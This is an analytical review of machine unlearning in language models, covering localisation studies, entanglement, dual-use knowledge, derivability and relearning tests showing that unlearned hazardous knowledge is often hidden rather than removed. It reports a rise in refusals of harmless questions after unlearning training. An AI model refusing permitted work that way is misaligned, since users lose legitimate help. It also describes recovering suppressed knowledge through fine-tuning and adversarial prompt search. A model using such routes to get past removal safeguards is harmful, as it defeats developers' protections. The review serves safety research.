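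This experiment is weaker evidence than it might seem. The researchers estimated each part's importance with a shortcut that agreed only moderately with the actual effect of deleting that part. They also used a simple deletion strategy and acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might do better. They measured only the Python ability they wanted to keep, so the experiment doesn't show what else the model lost. Python is also common in training text, and further training on it may repair almost any damage, so a rare skill could behave differently.

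The curvature results and the pruning results are compatible because the curvature results concern directions, while the pruning results mostly concern neurons. A skill can have its own direction even if that direction spans hundreds of neurons that all serve other skills too. But directions can also overlap, as they do under superposition, and deleting one then removes a little of those it overlaps with.

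Michaud and colleagues argue that whether knowledge can be separated depends on what makes models so general. If a model is a large collection of circuits, each specialised for a particular task, it should in principle be possible to keep some and discard others, but there may be little to separate if most of its abilities come from a single general algorithm. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest a mixture, in which logical reasoning depends mostly on shared structure, while reciting a text or naming a chief executive depends much more on structure that few other tasks use.

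### Finding a fact in a trained model

Even if a piece of knowledge has its own place in the weights, a developer still has to find it. A common method is to change the activations in one part of a model while it answers a question and measure how much the answer changes. Researchers who believe they have located a fact this way often confirm it by editing the weights there and checking that the model answers differently.

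Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that when an edit in one place succeeds, an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well. A successful edit therefore does not show that its location was necessary or the best available, or that edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason the usual method can mislead. When a model names the sport an athlete plays, some layers first look up the fact and add it to the activations. Other parts then extract it and turn it into an answer. Extraction strongly affects the answer, so methods that trace the answer tend to find the parts that do the extracting. But many facts share those parts, and editing them can change the answer while leaving the fact in the activations.

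To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and noted the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then edited facts in three open models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, they edited the models to associate 16 or 64 athletes, from a set of 1,567, with a different sport. Every method of choosing weights could change the same number of weights, so any difference in results came from where those weights were.

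Edits based on tracing the answer often did no better than edits to the whole model, and sometimes did worse. After edits to the lookup layers, the original facts were less likely to reappear when the questions were multiple-choice, and further training recovered them more slowly or not at all. This is good evidence that editing the right location can help, at least for simple facts.

It is less clear that the method would work for a dangerous capability. Every athlete in the set played one of three sports, which made it easy to train a classifier. For more varied facts, the researchers had to trace connections between parts of the model instead. Most experiments also replaced one answer with another, which is easier to define than removing a body of knowledge.

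Lee, Hwang and colleagues asked in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) whether unlearning benefits from this kind of targeting. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and the one by Hase and colleagues as showing that successful unlearning and editing do not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes Lee and colleagues' result more cautiously, as showing that the weights a method links to some knowledge are not necessarily the only ones through which a model can forget it.

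This may mean that the knowledge has no particular place, or that it has one the methods fail to find. In either case, targeted unlearning would work no better than any other kind. It is hard to determine which is true by experimenting on an ordinary model, because nobody knows where the knowledge is.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues got round this problem by deciding where the knowledge would go before the model learned it. They divided profiles of 1,200 fictional people into six groups, then trained two open models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of these profiles and ordinary text. Training on each group could change only that group's share of the weights, a randomly chosen 5 per cent of a pool containing most of the model's weights. Training on ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the researchers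 knew which weights an ideal unlearning method would change.

They tested three existing methods. SimNPO, which Krishnan and colleagues also used, can change any weight. AlphaEdit changes layers that earlier research had linked to factual recall, and MemFlex uses the training signal to find modules where the forget and retain sets differ. For comparison, they also tested an "oracle", a simple unlearning method that was given the right weights in advance and changed only those.

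To measure precision, the researchers calculated the probability that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of editing than a random weight from outside it. A method that edits indiscriminately scores 0.5 and a perfectly targeted one scores 1. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of tokens the model still got right, and the general exam is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

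| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change on general exam, points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Precision was low for every existing method. None scored above 0.516 on either model or any of the four kinds of personal detail, even though the researchers scored each method by the rule that favoured it most. MemFlex matched the oracle in every other column of the table, yet it did not target the right weights any more than others. Evidently, changes almost anywhere in the weights can stop a model from giving an answer.

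The methods differed once the researchers tried to recover the email addresses. They recovered large parts of the forget set after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, and smaller parts after SimNPO. The oracle leaked least. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, and in one case MemFlex leaked nothing. Precise targeting therefore clearly helps with some kinds of information, but its benefit for others is uncertain.

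The comparison also lacks a useful control. The oracle differed from the other methods in its unlearning procedure as well as in its knowledge of the right weights, and the researchers did not report the same procedure without that knowledge. Some of its advantage may come from the procedure. The target was also unusually difficult, because the right weights were scattered at random through the model, whereas AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole modules. (Boglioni and colleagues checked whether these two methods were more precise within the modules they had selected, and they were not.)

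LACUNA shows what could happen if knowledge had a known place in the weights, but not that it has one in ordinary models. There are some signs that it doesn't. The models memorised much less when each group could use only 5 per cent of the weights instead of all of them, and too little to be useful at 1 or 2 per cent. This suggests that a model trained without such a limit spreads these facts more widely. Boglioni and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that attribution methods link largely the same neurons to different memorised passages. They accept that memories in ordinary models may not always be very localised, and suggest that it may be better for developers to confine sensitive material during training.

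### LOCUS

The most encouraging results come from LOCUS, a method that Das and Roy tested on actual WMDP questions. It pairs hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic, then swaps activations between them to measure how necessary and how sufficient each module is for answering the hazardous question correctly. It then estimates which directions in the most important modules distinguish the hazardous questions from the harmless ones, and removes the part of those directions that ordinary text doesn't use. Finally, it trains a small share of the weights in those modules so that the model does worse on hazardous questions, while avoiding changes that would affect general performance.

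In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, LOCUS reduced average WMDP accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of the model's performance on general tests. Two smaller models gave similar results. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so Qwen3-8B still had more than a third of its original advantage over chance. When Das and Roy used LOCUS only on biology, accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.8 to 37.8 per cent, while accuracy on cybersecurity and chemistry each fell by less than one percentage point.

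The choice of modules seems to have mattered. Intervening on random sets of modules generally lowered WMDP accuracy less than intervening on equally large localised sets, especially when the sets were small. Removing the localisation step also harmed the balance between forgetting and general performance more than removing any other step. In the three models, the most important fifth of the modules accounted for 58, 51 and 47 per cent of the total effect on hazardous answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected if every module mattered equally.

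This concentration falls short of what the premise requires, because about half of the effect came from the other four fifths of the modules. Das and Roy also did not report how concentrated ordinary subjects are, so the same modules might be just as important for harmless biology. Their measurements of directions do show some overlap with general text. Between 19 and 32 per cent of the space spanned by the hazardous directions lay within the space that general text uses most, whereas the overlap would be under 2 per cent for randomly chosen directions. LOCUS is designed to leave this shared part unchanged.

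The numbers should also be treated with some caution, because they aren't all consistent. When Das and Roy ranked the modules separately for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, the top fifth accounted for only 40 to 49 per cent of the effect. This is odd, because a set of modules chosen for one subject should capture at least as much of that subject's effect as a set chosen for all three.

The figure for gradient ascent, the main rival method, has a similar problem. Das and Roy report that it kept 87.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's general performance, but in their detailed results it kept less than 86 per cent on each of the five tests, and averaging those as the paper prescribes gives about 79 per cent. This error makes LOCUS look less impressive than it should, and LOCUS's own total of 95.8 per cent does follow from the detailed results. But Das and Roy have not released their code, so other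 researchers can't easily check which figures are right. They also didn't try LOCUS on LACUNA, where they could have checked whether it chose the right weights.

LOCUS did leave less of the knowledge visible inside the model than rival methods. Simple classifiers picked out the right answers to biology questions from Qwen3-8B's middle layers only about 31.5 per cent of the time after LOCUS, compared with about 67 or 68 per cent after rival methods. But when Das and Roy trained the edited model further, its accuracy on biology questions rose from 37.8 to 58.4 per cent, recovering about three quarters of what it had lost. Accuracy rose more slowly than after the other methods they tested, but still quickly enough that much of the knowledge probably remained in weights that LOCUS had not changed, or in the directions that the knowledge shares with ordinary text.

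## Whether dangerous knowledge can be parted from ordinary skill

The third premise of the separability argument is that dangerous knowledge does not depend on ordinary skills and that a model cannot rebuild it from them. Knowledge can be entangled with abilities worth keeping in three ways, any of which could make the premise false.

Dangerous knowledge may be hard to separate from ordinary skill for three reasons. It may share weights or representations with other knowledge, so that editing one changes the other. It may be dual use, so that the knowledge to delete is also the knowledge to keep. Or the model may be able to infer it from other things it knows, even if the weights hold no separate copy. Better tools might overcome the problem of shared weights, but they can't do much about dual use, and even a perfect deletion fails if the model can work out the answer again.

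### Superposition

A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If each piece of knowledge had its own such direction, a developer could delete one piece without affecting the rest. But under superposition a model uses many more than n directions, so they have to overlap slightly. This works because any one passage of text involves only a few pieces of the model's knowledge, and two overlapping directions interfere only when a passage activates both.

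The smallest example has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. If u and v are two of these directions, each of length 1, deleting u turns v into

v − (u·v)u, which has squared length 1 − (u·v)².

Here u·v is −0.5, so each of the two surviving features keeps 75 per cent of its squared length. They now point in opposite directions, so they cancel whenever both are present.

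Deleting a direction does less damage to the others in a larger layer. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, so deleting one removes about 0.02 per cent of the other's squared length. Deleting 400 random directions removes nearly 10 per cent of the squared length of each remaining direction. A model could therefore lose a single fact with no visible damage, but losing a whole subject could damage it throughout. Real directions aren't random, and related subjects probably overlap more than unrelated ones.

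Superposition also complicates the argument that rare knowledge is easier to separate. Rare features can overlap with others with the least interference, because they are seldom active at the same time. On this reasoning, a network would probably store rare knowledge in directions it also uses for other things, although the curvature results suggest that some rare knowledge has partly separate directions.

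### An experiment on entanglement

Researchers had long assumed that shared representations make unlearning more destructive, but earlier studies varied only the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept both fixed and varied the model.

Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models, with 254 million weights each, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, were the forget set. The models differed in how much of their training used a form of gradient routing that let biology articles change only a small group of weights in each layer. One model had no routing, one had it throughout, and the others had it for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of training. A developer would normally use this technique to delete those weights later, but the researchers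 left them in place because they only wanted to vary how entangled biology was with everything else.

To check that this had worked, they used three measures of how far the models' final-layer activations on biology articles lay from those on other articles. All three showed the separation growing as the share of routed training rose, with most of the change between 40 and 60 per cent.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first, weighted gradient ascent, applies gradient ascent mainly to tokens the model predicts confidently and also trains normally on the retain set. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. Each model's results came from several settings and five random seeds.

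The models were compared at the point where unlearning had raised their loss on biology by 0.4 nats. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the most disentangled models showed about a quarter as much damage on the retain set as the most entangled one. With weight divergence regularisation, they showed about three quarters as much.

The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. The differences for weight divergence regularisation were within the margin of error. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20 per cent routed training did about as well as the most disentangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues also accept that their training may have changed something besides entanglement. The obvious candidate is localisation, since routing gathers biology into a few weights, which might make unlearning easier regardless of entanglement. The models were also tiny,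 and the target was all of biology rather than a dangerous part of it.

Even so, this is the best evidence that shared structure causes some of the collateral damage in unlearning. It also suggests that entanglement varies in degree and that developers can reduce it during training.

The researchers set aside articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science as a separate group. None of the methods trained on these articles, so performance on them was unprotected and fell more than on the retain set. Under weighted gradient ascent, the most entangled model again lost about four times as much performance on these articles as the disentangled models did. Under RMU, the models' losses followed no clear order.

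### Dual use and neighbouring subjects

Some harmful knowledge is part of a useful skill, however a model's weights store it. Anyone who writes secure software has to know how attackers break insecure software, and a pharmacist has to know which combinations of medicines are dangerous.

Barez and colleagues point out that removing dangerous knowledge can create a safety problem. A model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect them, or to avoid them in new situations. The researchers add that the same detail can be appropriate for a security professional to have and dangerous for someone else. Deleting it removes it for both, because all users share the same weights.

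Li and colleagues faced this problem when they tested RMU, which they used to unlearn biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry. Though otherwise optimistic about unlearning, they were less sure that the safety benefit in chemistry would outweigh the damage to the model's general capabilities. They still thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazards. Das and Roy later included chemistry in their tests of LOCUS and reported little loss on general tests, so some of the earlier caution may have reflected the limits of 2024 tools. But general tests are a poor measure of losses in the subjects nearest the target.

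An average score can hide the loss of introductory knowledge in subjects close to the unlearning targets, as it did when RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B, an open model. RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent. The score on the broad MMLU exam fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, and college biology and college computer science held up. But scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the targets. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a fall of 30 points in two of them would lower an equally weighted average by only about one point.

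Li and colleagues attribute some of this to their retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and so didn't show RMU where to stop removing knowledge. They had also collected ordinary biology and cybersecurity text to use as retain data, but RMU worked better without it, because retain text that resembled the forget set tended to teach the model the unlearned material again. This is a small but direct sign of entanglement, since training the model to keep related knowledge also helped it keep the knowledge meant to be removed.

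One proposed answer to dual use is structured access, in which a company offers the unlearned model to the public and the original to people it has vetted, such as virologists and security researchers. This can't work for an open-weight model, because defenders and attackers download the same file.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024). They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests, then asked 100 harmless questions on related subjects. For example, a model that had unlearned how to steal card details had to explain how cash machines work. The Llama model still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 per cent of these questions, and the Mistral model to 99 per cent.

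These questions were much easier to separate from the harmful material than virology is from biological weapons, since most people could explain roughly how a cash machine works without knowing anything about fraud. The training also taught the models to refuse, and on a separate set of harmless questions worded to look dangerous, the Llama model's refusals rose from 4.0 to 29.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic study of lost harmless knowledge to future work. Together with the RMU results, their finding suggests that the damage depends on how close knowledge is to the target, with general explanations usually surviving and closely related specialist knowledge often being lost.

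### The derivability argument

Critics of unlearning also argue that even if a developer could delete any fact with perfect precision, a model could still infer the deleted fact from others it knows. Suppose a model knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada (A), that Ottawa is in Ontario (B), and that Canada's capital is therefore in Ontario (C). If a developer removes every trace of C from the weights, the model can still combine A and B to answer correctly when asked which province contains Canada's capital. The developer has three options for preventing this.

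One way to remove C, which follows from A and B, is to remove A or B as well. The model will then be unable to name the capital of Canada or say where Ottawa is, depending on which was removed, though neither fact was the target. If C also follows from other pairs of facts, at least one fact from each pair must be removed too.

Another option is to remove the model's ability to combine facts. But the model uses the same ability to work out which state contains the capital of India's neighbour or the head office of a bank, and without it the model would be of little use for anything.

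The last option is to teach an exception, so that the model combines such facts for every country except Canada. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules more easily than rules with exceptions, so the critics expect the exception to be either too narrow or too broad. An exception that is too narrow would let the model give the answer when somebody asks for the province where Canada's parliament meets, while one that is too broad would damage the model's reasoning about Canada or about capitals in general.

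The last step of the argument is the weakest. Networks learn many exceptions, such as "mice" as the plural of "mouse". But ordinary text supports that exception whenever the word appears, whereas the exception about Ottawa conflicts with almost everything else a model knows about the city. We can probably conclude that a lasting exception is difficult to teach, but not that it is impossible.

The argument also applies only to facts that follow from other facts. Its proponents accept this and say unlearning may work for private data, little-known copyrighted text and other rare items, or for a cluster of facts with few links to the rest of a model's knowledge. A telephone number is the clearest case, because a model cannot deduce it from other facts. Barez and colleagues likewise regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because it involves specific, identifiable pieces of data.

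### Forgetting a family relationship

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested the argument using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, along with 48 rules such as "if B's father is A, then A's child is B". They call a fact deeply unlearned if it no longer follows, by these rules, from the facts the model still has.

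For each target there is at least one minimal set of facts, U*, whose removal is just enough to block every deduction. If U is the set of facts that a method actually removes, its recall is

|U ∩ U*| / |U*|,

the share of the necessary facts that it removed. Its accuracy is the share of all the facts outside U* that the model keeps. A perfect method scores 1 on both. There are often several minimal sets, so the researchers used whichever one the method had come closest to removing. Forgetting a single relationship can mean removing more than ten facts.

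The study tested four unlearning methods on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, taking one target fact at a time from a list of 55. No method averaged at least 80 per cent on any model for both the share of necessary facts removed and accuracy on the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest. By the time it had removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts, accuracy on the others had fallen to 77 per cent, so the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts it had learned about the family to forget one relationship. The losses were greatest among other family relationships and smaller among biographical details such as jobs and birthplaces.

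Gradient ascent succeeded with little loss when the aim was only to stop the model from answering the direct question. This is the narrow exception that the critics predict, in which the model no longer states the relationship but retains the facts that imply it.

The test was somewhat unfair to the methods, because they received only the target fact and not the other facts they needed to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, supplied those other facts as well. They used facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels, which two much larger open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, had learned in pretraining. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts that could be deduced from other facts in the most ways. For example, if Ron and Ginny have the same parents, they must be siblings.

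They compared three forget sets. The smallest contained only the 100 targets, and the largest added every supporting fact their search had found. The middle one used a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the smallest total weight that breaks every known route to the target. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. The table shows results for one of five unlearning methods, a version of negative preference optimisation that also trains on a retain set. "Routes weakened" runs from 0, if the model's confidence in the supporting facts is unchanged, to 1, if every route is broken. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before.

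| Model | Facts unlearned | Routes weakened | Nearby facts | General exam | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |
| Qwen | Targets and all support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Gemma | None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
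| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |
| Gemma | Targets and all support | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |

Removing all the support broke nearly every route, but it also changed more than a third of the answers about nearby facts in Qwen and four fifths in Gemma. The minimum cut did far less damage. It broke almost as many routes in Qwen but left many usable in Gemma.

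Plain gradient ascent was even worse for Gemma. When it removed all the support, the scores for nearby facts and for reasoning fell to zero, the crudest form of the critics' second option. The general exam score was still 0.738, so anyone relying on that exam alone would have seen little sign of the damage.

Ordinary unlearning did better in these results than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it an illusion of forgetting. With the other four methods, unlearning only the targets already scored about 0.8 for routes weakened in Qwen, presumably because the damage spread to the supporting facts. The score measures how well the model still knows those facts, not whether it can use them to deduce the target.

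Scale is a more serious problem. As the number of targets in Qwen rose from 50 to 100 to 200, the average score with the minimum cut fell from 0.99 to 0.92 to 0.73. A hazardous subject would contain many more facts. But facts about families imply one another unusually often, and the researchers chose the targets with the most routes. Neither study shows how many routes lead to a typical piece of dangerous knowledge.

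### Inferring what the training text never states

The supporting facts so far were all explicit, but a model might also infer something that its training text only hints at. This matters to anyone who hopes to censor a subject. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that together implied a harmless fact that none of them stated.

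In one task, the training documents gave only the distances and directions between "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with about 5,000 such statements for each hidden city. After training, and without the statements in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris, and could name its country and a common food there, more often than the baseline. In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition and compute its inverse. The models did all this without writing out any reasoning.

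GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. But performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar finding, that models trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked, although nobody has described it to them.

Treutlein and colleagues intended the hidden city as an analogy for a dangerous fact removed from the training text. The analogy is imperfect because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including roughly how far it is from other places, and only had to attach a new label to it. A model that has never seen a subject has no such knowledge to draw on. The clues were also far more concentrated than hints scattered through ordinary text would be.

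In other respects the experiment probably understates the risk. Both models are several generations old, and current ones can reason in writing at length before answering. This makes it much easier for them to combine facts deliberately, which is all the derivability argument requires.

### Whether abler models will rebuild what is missing

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically localised, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, and are therefore spread more widely through the weights. They argue that the effect of particular training examples is relatively easy to remove. General knowledge that comes from many documents is harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. Abilities that arise when basic skills combine are the hardest, because no identifiable set of examples is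 responsible for them.

The distinction between knowledge and capabilities is useful, but the evidence in earlier sections does not fit it neatly. Some facts are hard to locate, and small networks sometimes keep whole skills in separate neurons. The account of models rebuilding capabilities from harmless parts also relies mostly on illustrative examples.

Sceptics make a similar objection to data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of training. In tests so far, filtering has left models' general ability largely intact, but sceptics suspect that it works only because the models aren't very clever. They argue that a model that understood chemistry and biology could work out much of what was missing, helped by traces of it in news reports, fiction and neighbouring sciences. On this view, the only sure protection would be to remove those sciences or the ability to reason, which would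 make the model too limited for anyone to want.

The same question came up when Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues announced GRAM, a way of training a model so that a developer can later switch off its knowledge of a chosen subject. A reader asked whether this would still be useful once models could keep learning and re-derive whatever they lacked. The reply gave two reasons why removal would still help if someone put a huge amount of virology in the model's prompt. The company running a closed model could spot the material and intervene before the model produced anything dangerous. Working through millions of tokens also takes far more computing power than answering from memory.

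Both points are right, but only the second applies to an open-weight model, and the price of computing power keeps falling. The remaining protection depends on how hard the derivation is. If rebuilding some piece of knowledge takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is p^20. That is about 12 per cent if p is 0.9, but about 82 per cent if p is 0.99. The calculation is crude, since real mistakes aren't independent and a model can check its work, but it shows how a gap in a model's knowledge could give good protection in one generation and very little in the next.

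Better reasoning can't supply everything, though. A model that can reason about the chemistry of glazes can explain why a pot cracked in the kiln, but it can't deduce which recipe a particular pottery settled on after years of failed firings, because that depended on the pottery's clay, its kiln and a good deal of luck. The model could suggest recipes, but somebody would still have to test them. Much practical knowledge was likewise found by experiment and can't be deduced from textbook principles.

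This is the best reply to the derivability argument. If dangerous expertise consists largely of such practical details, removing them could set a novice back a long way even if the model still knew all the underlying science. An expert would lose less, because experts are better able to fill the gaps by experiment. If the expertise consists largely of reasoning from common principles, removal will achieve little, and less with each new model. Real cases presumably contain some of both, in proportions that differ between fields. Cybersecurity looks harder to protect than biology or chemistry, because a model with access to a computer can try things out itself, whereas those fields require somebody to do the laboratory work.

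## Suppression, removal and what relearning shows

The fourth premise of the separability argument is that a developer can permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model. LOCUS gave some reason to doubt this, since further training restored most of what it had taken out. But that result could be due to a flaw in LOCUS alone. The premise fails for unlearning in general only if methods that change a finished model's weights generally suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

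### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods are further training with an unusual loss. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, write that loss in a general form:

loss = λ_f × forget term + λ_r × retain term + γ × distance from the original weights.

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The optional last term discourages large changes to the weights. The multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. Methods differ mainly in their forget term.

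Gradient ascent uses the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so its forget term is the average of ln p over the tokens of the forget set, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. This average has no lower limit. Halving a token's probability lowers ln p by 0.69, whether p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from two in a million to one in a million. Training therefore keeps lowering these probabilities long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the damage spreads to the rest of the model. Researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

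*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a simple fix, known as NPO. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as a collection of rejected ones. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The forget term is the average of

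(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero, so does this term, and it can't go any lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making NPO more stable than gradient ascent. The pressure to make the text still less probable is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times the pressure under gradient ascent. That factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than it used to be. (If β is close to zero the factor stays close to 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.)

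RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on activations and not on probabilities. Its loss has two parts, both measured at a single layer:

forget term = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

retain term = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

loss = forget term + α × retain term

Here h(t) is the layer's activations when the model reads token t, and h₀(t) is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared length. The direction u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training. c sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

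The forget term pulls the activations for every piece of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer, so the model can't respond coherently. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

RMU worked well by the usual measures. It cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent in Yi-34B and from 74.8 to 34.0 per cent in Mixtral-8x7B, two larger open models. Neither lost more than two points on MMLU, a general exam. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial prompts quickly got answers out of the original Yi-34B but only gibberish out of the unlearned one, although the researchers tried just one biology question and one cybersecurity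 question.

Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, and they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also said their work did not address relearning in open models.

### Why hiding is enough

The forget terms in gradient ascent and NPO measure how probable the forgotten text is, and the one in RMU measures the activations at one layer. None of them measures whether the weights still hold the knowledge. Suppose 100 weights hold a fact and one more passes it to the rest of the network. Setting that one weight to zero stops the answer as completely as setting all 101 to zero, so the forget term is the same in both cases. The retain term and any penalty on distance from the original weights favour the smaller change. Training also starts from the original weights and moves in small steps, so it is likely to hide the fact before erasing it.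 By then, the gradient of NPO's forget term is almost zero.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in networks small enough to trace. Each network compressed 16 features into a layer of four units, then reconstructed them. In 30 networks, they arranged for two features to use opposite ends of the same direction, then trained the network to stop reconstructing one of them. They scored each network by how often its output was higher for an input that contained the feature than for one that didn't. The average score fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where guessing would score 0.5.

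They then restored a single number, the bias, to its earlier value, which raised the score to 0.820. The bias is a constant that the network adds before it sets negative values to zero. The network had still been computing the feature, but the changed bias had pushed the result below zero.

In that experiment the researchers had frozen the weights that build the internal representation, which guaranteed that the feature would survive there. When they let those weights change as well, the score stayed at 0.501 after they restored the bias. A simple classifier could hardly find the feature in the hidden layer either, though more flexible ones still detected traces of it. So a loss that allows a feature to be hidden doesn't always produce that result, and the outcome depends heavily on which weights can change. When Li and colleagues used RMU, they left most layers unchanged.

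### A test that separates hiding from removal

The experiment that framed the question for large models came from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They start with a strict definition. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has removed the answer, then the weights it leaves behind should give no clue to which year is right. In the notation of information theory,

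I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They use a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. After the model unlearns all of them, the researchers train it on some and measure its accuracy on the rest. The usual objection to relearning tests is that the training could teach the model the answers it is tested on, but it can't do so here because the facts are independent.

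Suppose there are 1,000 such facts, each tested by a question with four options, and the original model gets 80 per cent of them right. After unlearning, it gets 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers train it on 800 of the facts and test it on the other 200. If the knowledge is gone, the model still has to guess and gets about 50 right. If the knowledge is only hidden, training on the 800 facts may uncover the other 200 as well, and the model might get 150 right, compared with 160 for the original.

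Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. In the example it is 150/160, or 94 per cent. The rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so complete removal would give 50/160, or 31 per cent, not zero.

They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and a method that trains the model on false answers. The knowledge from pretraining consisted of the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They considered versions of each method that lowered the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep by no more than 5 per cent. The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent in every case. In the round-number example, a rate of 88 per cent means about 141 right answers, or 83 per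 cent of the original model's advantage over guessing. The test also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

Deeb and Roger made unlearning stronger to check whether the retain term had kept the methods from removing the knowledge. The dates still came back when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25 per cent. Knowledge also often returned when they dropped the retain term altogether. The methods were badly damaging the model without removing the knowledge they targeted.

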